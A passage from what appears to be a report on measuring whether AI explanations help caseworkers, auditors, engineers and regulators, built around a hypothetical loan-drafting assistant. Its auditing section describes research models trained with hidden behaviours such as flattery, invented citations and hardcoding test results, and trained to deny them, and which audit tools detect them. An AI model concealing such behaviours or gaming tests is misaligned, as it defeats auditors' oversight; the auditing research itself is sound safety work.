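The rate of planted errors matters too. The model was wrong on 40 per cent of the LSAT questions, and 30 per cent of the answers about conservation were wrong. These high error rates may have kept people more alert than they would be in ordinary work. If only 2 per cent of the parts in the bank's real drafts are wrong, a realistic test with 50 errors would need 2,500 parts, or 500 letters, for each condition.

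## Whether explanations help operators run and audit their systems

Other bank staff besides caseworkers might use explanations. Auditors look for faults that nobody has reported, engineers repair known faults, product managers decide which features to keep, and compliance staff answer to regulators. Monitorability scores apply to another job, watching the assistant's reasoning for signs of trouble as it works. Success means something different in each job, so good results in one are weak evidence about the others.

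### Auditing for faults nobody has reported

A tool is useful to auditors if they find more with it than without it. The difference is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Researchers plant faults in a system so that they know what there is to find and can calculate a success rate. Suppose the bank trains a test copy of the assistant to refuse applicants who recently changed jobs, and tells its auditors only that something is wrong. If four out of ten auditors find the fault by questioning the assistant, and six out of ten others find it when they can also see the active features, the uplift is 20 percentage points. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Auditors can't take part again once they have learned the answer, but a model acting as the auditor can repeat the test any number of times without remembering earlier attempts.

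In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of exercise on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To make the four versions for each behaviour, the researchers trained the model on either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to admit the behaviour when asked.

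The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse normally with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
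| Text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated inputs | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated inputs | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools all prompt the model from outside, in formats where it has been trained less to hide the behaviour. In text completion, for example, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. A second model writes many varied inputs, and the investigator reads the outputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than conversation alone. The tools give the investigator more of the model's behaviour to read, but they don't explain it. A bank that rents its model may not be able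 to use them, because the service may allow only the ordinary chat format.

Five other tools worked on the model's internals. Three read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word predictions. The other two steered the model by changing its activations. On average, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, but hardly changed it for models trained on conversations (33.5 to 34.4 per cent). With the stronger concealment method, the investigator's success rate was almost 4 points lower with these tools than without them.

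Tools that read activations can still help a lot in particular cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On the version trained on documents with weaker concealment, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder's features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But text completion with generated inputs found the behaviour in 15 runs without any access to activations.

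Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigation. On models that cheat at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. A method that scores well on its own may therefore be useless to auditors, so the bank should test the tool and the auditor together.

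The hardest models were those trained on conversations with the stronger concealment method. On these models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made results worse. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resemble a real system with a real fault, so the average uplift of 22.5 points for text completion may greatly overstate the benefit to the bank's own audit.

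### Finding the cause of a behaviour somebody has noticed

Once an auditor has noticed something odd, the next task is to find out what causes it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviours in ordinary use and tests their causes by editing prompts:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
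2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, generates 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the parameter names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 answers. Gemma had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

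The researchers turned such experiments into a simulatability test. A strong model reads the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the rate by 50 points or more and as ineffective if it had changed it by 15 or less. The ineffective edits are hard to rule out because the agent had thought them promising enough to try.

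In some conditions, the predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The scores below are for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to an effective edit than to an ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Exchange only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
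|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

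The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 8 to 16 per cent of the edits, depending on the tool and on whether the edit was effective, usually towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on effective edits and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

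In one exchange from an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's texts were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor attributed the lookup to this and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, which was less accurate than the estimate it had made from the exchange alone.

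The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. A judge reviewed the autoencoder's texts for 479 effective edits and found an explicit statement that one caused the other in three cases. This supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does. Vaguer hints of a connection appeared for 47 per cent of the effective edits and 30 per cent of the ineffective ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the exchange alone.

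### Why the tools helped with planted behaviours

According to Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read activations do better in exercises such as *AuditBench* because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active in its internals when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can succeed by listing concepts that seem out of place. But when Gemma misread the random-number function, nothing was out of place. The cause was the word "max" in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out that this word mattered and others did not.

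The bank's assistant could have faults of both kinds. If the letters it was trained on taught it to distrust people from one district, someone reading its activations might notice the district's name appearing in cases that never mention it. The assistant might also refuse an applicant because of an ambiguous phrase in her covering message. The phrase would appear in the activations, but so would the rest of the message, so the reader might not be able to tell that the phrase caused the refusal.

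This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also set different tasks, since the investigator had to identify a behaviour in *AuditBench* and the cause of a behaviour in CHIVE. They used different investigators, and the one in *AuditBench* could talk to the model. A cleaner test would give the same investigator the same task on planted and natural behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that people can make an edit and see its effect instead of predicting it. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. Testing ten edits to a loan application, at 30 drafts per edit, would take 300 drafts. An engineer who already suspects that the employment gap matters needs to test only one edit.

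They consider their result important mainly for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Operators would most like help from activations on these questions, and a tool's failure on questions researchers can check is a reason to trust it less on these. But the failure may not carry over to them. The predictors could only read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment, and this restriction excluded methods that intervene on a model's internals. Better tools might also extract causes that the current ones miss, and nobody knows how many of the effects even a perfect reader of activations could predict.

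The pipeline also has limits as a replacement for explanations. It excludes behaviours that occur in fewer than 30 per cent of answers, but a bank would care about a fault that spoils one letter in 50. With 30 drafts per edit, such a fault would often not appear at all, so the engineers would need many more drafts. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and do not treat the written explanations as established fact, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

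The researchers also used the measured effects to train models to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral question and the model agreed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that it would have said something else without the user's opinion. Afterwards, it gave this answer in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its response and 9 per cent of those where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same exchanges as an outsider, gave this answer about Qwen3-8B in 67 and 12 per cent of them respectively.

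But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. This contrasts with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, and suggests that an operator loses little by asking a capable outside model instead of the model itself. When models were trained to write full explanations, those explanations helped weak readers predict the model but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

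### Debugging

A direct test of an explanation compares how many faults engineers repair, and how quickly, with and without it. The evidence for generative systems is less direct. Hirsch and colleagues traced a research system's citation errors to one component, and a new instruction to that component improved the citations. The trace guided the repair, but nobody measured how well engineers would have done by reading the faulty reports instead.

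Karvonen and colleagues describe the original work on natural-language autoencoders as one of the few public cases in which an interpretability tool suggested hypotheses for debugging. It includes four examples:

- A model answered an English prompt in Russian. Its training data contained prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.
- A model gave the right answer to a sum and kept quiet about a calculator result that contradicted it. It had already worked out the answer itself.
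- A model writing a couplet had a rhyme in mind before it began the second line.
- A model kept returning to a wrong answer although its reasoning reached the right one. It had memorized the problem with the wrong answer.

To test whether the tool was needed, the researchers described each behaviour, without mentioning the cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predates the publication of the examples. They asked for five hypotheses each time. In 74 of 80 attempts, the first three hypotheses included the cause that the tool had suggested. The weakest result was 6 out of 10, for one of the models on the Russian reply.

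There are only four cases, and one of them is not a fault. The people who described the behaviours already knew the causes, and their descriptions may have hinted at them. Even a good guess has to be checked. An engineer with three hypotheses about the Russian reply still has to inspect the training data to find out which is right, and a tool that ranked them correctly would save time. CHIVE suggests that current tools are poor at this.

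Many of the faults operators encounter will lie in text that they wrote and can easily change. In another CHIVE investigation, a model invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. The cause was a line in its instructions telling it to respond with "NO other text", which left it no way to report the problem. Without that line, it reported the missing file. The experiment that found the cause also showed how to fix it, which an attribution score for the same line would not have done.

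### Product decisions

A product manager may want to know whether people use a feature more when it comes with explanations, and a company with many users can test this. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on YouTube Music, where one row of the home page suggests artists the listener has not played before. Google's Gemini model used each listener's history to propose new artists and wrote a sentence on why each would suit that listener.

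In a two-week trial, listeners who received this version engaged with the row 22.4 per cent more than others (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 27.9). A measure of how much they discovered rose 8.1 per cent (0.9 to 15.2). The comparison group also saw reasons, but from templates such as "For Fans of" followed by an artist's name. The trial therefore measured the advantage of tailored sentences over stock phrases, and didn't test what listeners would do with no reasons.

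The new version also changed which artists appeared, so the researchers switched off each part separately. Removing the written reasons reduced engagement almost as much as removing the whole system, while removing the new artists hardly changed it. The gain in engagement therefore came mainly from the written reasons, while the gain in discovery depended on both parts. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons.

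None of this tests faithfulness. Gemini wrote its sentence while proposing the artist, so the sentence may reflect why it made the proposal, but nobody checked. The system also attached Gemini's reasons to songs that the older recommendation models had found independently, and those reasons cannot explain the older models' choices. The template phrases were more faithful in one respect, because "For Fans of" appeared only when the system had calculated a high enough similarity between the recommended song and the named artist, and a song without a close enough match of some kind could not appear in the row. Listeners still responded better to Gemini's sentences, which were less closely connected to how the system worked.

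This is harmless if the worst outcome is a dull song, and engagement is a sensible measure for a music service, but it would be a bad one for the bank. If the bank tested two styles of refusal letter and chose the one that led to fewer complaints, it might end up with the letter that cites the 43 per cent and omits the employment gap, because that letter gives the applicant nothing to contest.

### What official bodies ask for

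The most detailed official thinking on scores comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria, to be applied in this order:

1. **Consistency:** similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. **Plausibility:** the explanation matches what experts would point to, such as the lesion in a breast scan.
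3. **Fidelity:** the explanation reflects how the model works. This is faithfulness under another name.
4. **Usefulness:** the explanation helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

The first three need no new human trials, so they can be used to screen explanations before the fourth, which does. The researchers applied them to two kinds of heat map on 150 synthetic breast scans. They did not measure usefulness, and their proposal is not a regulation.

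The order creates a problem for auditors. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that uses the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful heat map would highlight the background and score badly on plausibility. A manufacturer that rejected every explanation that failed the plausibility test would discard the one that exposed the fault. Filtering by plausibility makes more sense for explanations meant to reassure a doctor about a model that others have already checked.

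They set no threshold for any criterion and argue that each application needs its own, with a justification. Their case study covers only heat maps for images. The consistency criterion would need some adaptation for the bank, because its assistant can produce a refusal and a waiver from the same form.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists metrics for operators to choose from in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. One entry defines "faithfulness" as the share of claims in an answer that the supplied context supports. This measures grounding, but the entry presents it as a measure of explainability and describes it as testing whether explanations reflect the true factors behind an output. A compliance officer could copy the metric into an audit report in good faith and be wrong about what it measures. The metric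 has no pass mark, and the catalogue states that the OECD does not vet or endorse the entries.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, calls an operator a "deployer" and a developer a "provider". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among the high-risk uses. An assistant that proposes refusing loans could count as high-risk, depending on what the bank uses it for.

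The European Commission's *Article 13* text sets out the provider's main duty towards deployers. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The requirement for explanations is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", and the article specifies no metric or threshold for this.

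The bank would have its own duty to applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 also sets no numerical test. A grounding score could not show that the bank had complied, because it contains no information about the assistant's role in the decision.

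The dates changed in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026, with a transition to 2 December 2026 for marking by some existing systems |
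| Article 13, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until December 2027. The right to an explanation probably has little practical force before then. The duties already in force require operators to disclose the use of AI, but not to explain its outputs.

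The technical standards could still set a threshold, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. For now, the bank has to choose its own measures and be ready to defend them.

### Measures for each job

The last column of the table gives the option an operator should try before it pays for a more elaborate explanation tool.

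| Job | Measure that bears on it | Best evidence | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unreported faults | Share of planted faults found, with and without the tool | Sheshadri and colleagues: generated inputs raised success from 35.5% to as much as 58.0%, while tools that read activations helped on some models only | Question the system with many varied prompts |
| Finding the cause of a known behaviour | Accuracy in predicting the effect of edits | Karvonen and colleagues: no uplift from three tools that read activations | Edit the prompt and generate new answers |
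| Debugging | Faults repaired, with and without the explanation | Indirect: models guessed the tool's hypothesis from a description in 74 of 80 attempts | Ask a capable model for several hypotheses and test each one |
| Checking drafts | Errors missed and correct parts spoiled | Irons and colleagues: readers caught about 81% of wrong answers with source paragraphs and 41% with a model's explanation | Show the relevant passage of the source |
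| Product decisions | Users' behaviour in a randomized trial | Liu and colleagues: engagement rose 22.4% compared with template reasons | Template reasons filled in from the system's own calculations |
| Compliance | Whether deployers and affected people get the information the law requires | Legal texts, none of which sets a numerical threshold | State the system's role and the main grounds, then check those grounds by editing the input |

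## Whether explanation quality can be scored without its readers

Testing explanations on caseworkers and auditors is slow and expensive, so operators would like to score them without readers. This may be possible if an explanation is a description of the model, since its quality may then depend on how well it matches the model. But if an explanation is an answer to somebody's question, the same one may be good for one person and bad for another.

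### Faithfulness as a match with the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argued for leaving readers out of faithfulness scores. Because people cannot see a model's reasoning, they said, human judgments measure only plausibility. The philosopher Carl Hempel took a similar view of scientific explanation, comparing it to mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of who reads it.

This view is right that the caseworker's beliefs don't affect whether the employment gap led the bank's assistant to refuse the loan. But someone has to interpret a highlight or a sentence before anyone can test it, and the rule against human judgment doesn't specify whose interpretation to use. Jacovi and Goldberg's own survey includes a form of simulatability test with human readers, and two people who interpret an explanation differently would give it different scores.

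Jacovi and Goldberg soon revised their view. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its evidence comes from classifiers in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. However, the selector can determine the class itself and encode it in the pattern of words it picks, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another.

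Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the patterns contained such signals by training another model to predict the classifiers' decisions using only the positions of the selected words. The model was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and 54 to 69 per cent of the time on film reviews with two possible labels. The patterns therefore contain information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

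The loan assistant could have the same fault if it had two components. Suppose the first processes the whole form, rejects the application because of the employment gap, and passes on only the sentence about repayments. The second then drafts a refusal from that sentence. A highlight on the repayments would correctly show what the second component used, but the caseworker would think the repayments were why the assistant refused the loan.

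Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned" faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be accurate about what caused the decision and to convey this in the way its readers expect. Readers' expectations determine what the explanation claims, but not whether the claim is true. Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as a goal, because readers want to understand the decision, and an explanation designed to persuade them may work against that.

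### Explanations as answers to questions

Other philosophers give the reader a larger role. *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), argues that the term "explains" is "radically context-dependent". Van Fraassen treats explanatory power as a pragmatic virtue. Insofar as it goes beyond a theory's consistency and fit with observation, it is a reason to use the theory but not to think it true.

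In one of his illustrations, partly reprinted in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980), the owner of a tower says he built it in 1930 to mark where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 that year. His guest needs a moment to see why this is relevant. A structural engineer who asked about the height would probably have wanted to know about the foundations.

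According to AcaWiki's summary of *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, a why-question has three parts: a topic, a contrast class of alternatives, and a relevance relation, which determines what counts as an answer. For the caseworker, the topic is that the draft is a refusal, and the contrast class contains a refusal and a waiver. The caseworker might accept only facts on the form as relevant. An engineer asking about the same draft with the same alternatives might also accept an answer about the letters used to train the assistant.

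Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, supports this emphasis on the audience. As Jacovi and Goldberg summarize it, people explain in order to teach, to check what someone else understands, to assign blame or to persuade, and the same explanation can be understood differently in different settings. People also look for intentions. If a translation system always renders "doctor" in the masculine, users may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. Similarly, an applicant might take a letter that reports only a single calculation as evidence of a policy towards people like her.

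The main objection to van Fraassen came from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, who argued in 1987 that almost anything can explain almost anything unless something limits the relevance relation. If a loan applicant considered the phase of the moon relevant to lending, a true statement about the moon could explain why the lender refused her. Van Fraassen's defenders reply that this misreads him. In any case, he requires an acceptable theory before anyone can claim to have an explanation, so the audience's interests do not replace accuracy.

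The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats it as uncontroversial that people want different things explained. The claim that people's interests also determine whether an account explains a fully specified target is much more controversial. The entry reads van Fraassen as making this stronger claim. Only the stronger claim would rule out scoring explanations without readers, since the weaker one just requires evaluators to state the question first.

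### The case of credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues take a position between these two. They consider the general idea of faithfulness incomplete and use the setting to complete it, specifically the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

Their case study comes from the United States, where since 1976 a lender that turns down a consumer has had to give the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a principal reason. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their position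 or correct errors.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group related data into factors, such as credit history, and choose a reference profile that the model would approve. The method switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. These averages, called baseline Shapley values, add up to the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and the reference. The notice then names a fixed number of the highest-valued factors.

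Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks possible notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation. The bank's method therefore implicitly uses a faithfulness metric, and they can examine whether the setting justifies the choices built into it.

They conclude that the setting does justify one choice, a reference profile close to the boundary between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, so the standard for approval is the natural comparison. One of the regulators' two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A nearby reference also serves the educational purpose by showing the applicant what she needed to qualify. Suppose she has been in her job for six years and four years is enough to qualify. A comparison with someone who has 15 years could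 make length of employment a "principal reason", although she already meets the standard. The Wells Fargo method allows a reference near the boundary, but its published illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile, counted in the favourable direction, on every measure.

The treatment of factors that act together remains open. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four problems, and the score is the log-odds of default:

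| Factor | Effect on the score | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | +4, only together with high credit use | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | +4, only together with a short history | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score more than correcting either named factor. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

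Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if an applicant has either a short history or high credit use, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would score both factors at zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. The Shapley method would give each a score of 2. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, while testing single corrections highlights useful changes. The law does not settle which method should determine the order of the reasons.

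Shanklin and colleagues leave two other questions for future work: which response from the model should count in a notice's favour, and whether correlation is the right way to combine the results. They consider only decisions made by a model and a threshold, without a caseworker who might intervene.

The case supports their position, but it also shows that a setting may determine few of the choices behind a score. Credit notices come with a statute, an official interpretation and stated purposes, yet these justify only one of the choices examined. Most uses of a text assistant have no such rules, so two careful operators could choose differently, and their faithfulness scores would not be comparable.

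### One explanation and three readers

The bank's assistant can serve as a test of these positions. Suppose it explains its draft with the sentence "The application was refused because repayments are 43 per cent of income, above the limit of 40 per cent." As before, the assistant usually proposes a waiver for an applicant with high repayments and no employment gap. An engineer, an auditor and the applicant could each take the sentence to claim something different:

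| Reader | What the reader takes the sentence to claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The refusal depended on the repayments | Delete the repayments from the form | Supported, because the refusal becomes much less likely |
| Auditor | The assistant refuses applicants whose repayments exceed 40 per cent | Try other applicants above the limit | False, because those without an employment gap usually get a waiver |
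| Applicant | Nothing else on the form counted against her | Remove the gap and keep the repayments | False, because the assistant nearly always proposes a waiver |

Choosing which claim to test takes human judgment, but checking it does not, because each test gives the same result whoever runs it, apart from sampling error. If an engineer reported only the deletion test, the explanation would get a good faithfulness score, and the applicant would still believe something false about her refusal.

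This result fits Shanklin and colleagues' position best. It also fits the weaker version of the pragmatic account, because the readers have different questions. It does not support the stronger version, since none of the results depends on what a reader wants or believes. The bank could remove much of the ambiguity by adding a second sentence: "Without the gap in employment, the assistant would probably have proposed a waiver." All three readers would then probably understand the same true claim.

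The applicant, the auditor and the engineer might still not find the explanation equally useful. The applicant could contest the gap if the form recorded it wrongly. The auditor would need to know how often gaps change other decisions, and the engineer might already know about the problem.

### Which scores change with the reader

Scores for comprehensiveness, infidelity and the substitution test for citations do not depend on who reads the explanation, provided that evaluators fix the claim, the altered inputs and the model. Grounding is similar, although people have to judge it. If two staff members disagree about whether a clause supports a sentence, either one of them is mistaken or the clause is ambiguous. Their judgments measure grounding imperfectly, and evaluators can reduce the error by training the staff or adding more of them.

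Plausibility is different because readers can disagree about it without being mistaken. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor notices flawed reasoning. On subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, people may also give different but equally valid explanations. Treating one person's explanation as the correct one would then penalize the others.

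Usefulness also depends on the reader, since a faithful explanation may be too technical for the person who has to act on it. Simulatability and monitorability scores vary by reader too, even when all the readers are language models, since weak and strong readers gained different amounts.

A bank could try to avoid this variation by using the same panel of readers for every explanation tool. Suppose newcomers' accuracy rises by 9 percentage points with a highlighting tool and by 4 with written explanations, while experienced staff gain 1 and 6 points:

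| Panel | Average gain with highlights | Average gain with written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight newcomers, two experienced staff | 7.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Two newcomers, eight experienced staff | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |

Either panel would give repeatable scores if the bank kept it fixed, but the two panels prefer different tools, so the scores are standardized but still depend on the reader. Similarly, official fuel-economy figures come from a set driving cycle, which makes cars comparable but does not predict how much fuel a particular driver will use.

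Standardized scores are still useful if the panel resembles the people who will read the explanations. The bank should describe the panel and report results for newcomers and experienced staff separately. It can check how much the choice of panel affects the results by repeating the comparison with a second panel. If the panel consists of commercial language models, an update by the developer can change the panel without the bank's knowledge.

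### Language models in place of study participants

If readers are necessary, language models might stand in for them at a lower cost. In the broadest test of this, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier experiments on people and ran them with 14 language models as participants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They mostly compared how people and models ranked the explanations, because they did not expect the scores to match.

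A model that stands in for caseworkers can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are far too high. Suppose caseworkers catch 60 per cent of planted errors when they see source passages and 50 per cent when they see written explanations. If the model catches 85 and 80 per cent, its scores are 25 and 30 points too high, but it still ranks source passages first. If it catches 82 and 86 per cent, its scores are 22 and 36 points too high, and the order reverses. The ranking stays correct whenever the two overestimates differ by less than the true gap, which is 10 points here.

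The table shows the average rank correlation across the 14 models for each purpose. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The last column gives the number of models whose 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero.

| Purpose | What the models did | Average correlation | Models clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film, with six kinds of explanation | 0.76 | 13 |
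| Teaching | Learned a rule from examples with one of three kinds of explanation, then answered test questions | 0.71 | 11 |
| Reliance | Predicted people's incomes without AI advice or with one of two kinds of explained advice | 0.67 | 8 |
| Improving a model | Adjusted the training data of a diabetes classifier using one of three dashboards | 0.57 | 5 |
| Recourse | Rated their willingness to make the changes needed to get a loan | 0.51 | 14 |

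The recourse figure is the correlation between how small the required changes were and the model's score for willingness to make them, not a measure of agreement with people's rankings. People in the original experiment preferred smaller changes, and the models reproduced the direction of that finding.

Teaching, reliance and model improvement each involved only three conditions, so without ties their correlations can take only the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A random order would match the human one one-sixth of the time and correlate positively with it half the time. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly on teaching, six on model improvement and four on reliance. A value of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, and if these are the top two, the model ranks the wrong condition first. The models' results are also not independent confirmations, because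 all 14 were tested on the same few conditions.

The human rankings may be uncertain. In the original teaching experiment, the three groups scored 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent, and Kenny and colleagues caution that not every difference behind their reference rankings was statistically significant. The tasks were also adaptations. The original teaching experiment was about blood alcohol, but the models might have known the formula, so the researchers replaced it with an artificial rule. The reliance experiment had no condition in which people received AI advice without an explanation, so its comparison with unaided work cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation.

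Some models were much more consistent than others. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average, 0.88. Only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and o4-mini had confidence intervals entirely above zero for all five purposes. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly on teaching and reliance but scored −0.5 on model improvement. The model-improvement experiment had only 116 test cases, and almost half of the improvements examined came from getting one more case right.

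Kenny and colleagues also found that the models agreed with people more often when the difference between two explanations was larger. Across 26 comparisons, the correlation between the size of the difference in the human results and the share of models that reproduced it was 0.54. This limits the savings, because a small, inexpensive study of people could detect large differences anyway. The models are least dependable for the small differences typical of explanation tools, where an operator would most like to avoid a large study.

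Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 trials when a model stands in for people. On average, that many trials recovered 93 per cent of the pairwise orderings in the model's own ranking from the full data. More trials therefore make the model's ranking more consistent without making it more like a person's. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models to complement tests on people and do not expect the models to replace those tests.

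### Why matching ratings is not enough

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of conventional prediction models, such as one that predicts which customers will leave a phone company. GPT-5.4 played a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. As validation, 48 people rated explanations of one customer's case, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's.

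This figure comes from 32 pairs of averages, for four explanations and eight qualities. It therefore mixes agreement about which explanation is better with agreement about which qualities tend to get high ratings. In the full set of evaluations, GPT-5.4 gave clarity an average of 5.70 and actionability 2.89. A simple example shows how much this can matter:

| | Clarity of A | Clarity of B | Actionability of A | Actionability of B |
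|---|---|---|---|---|
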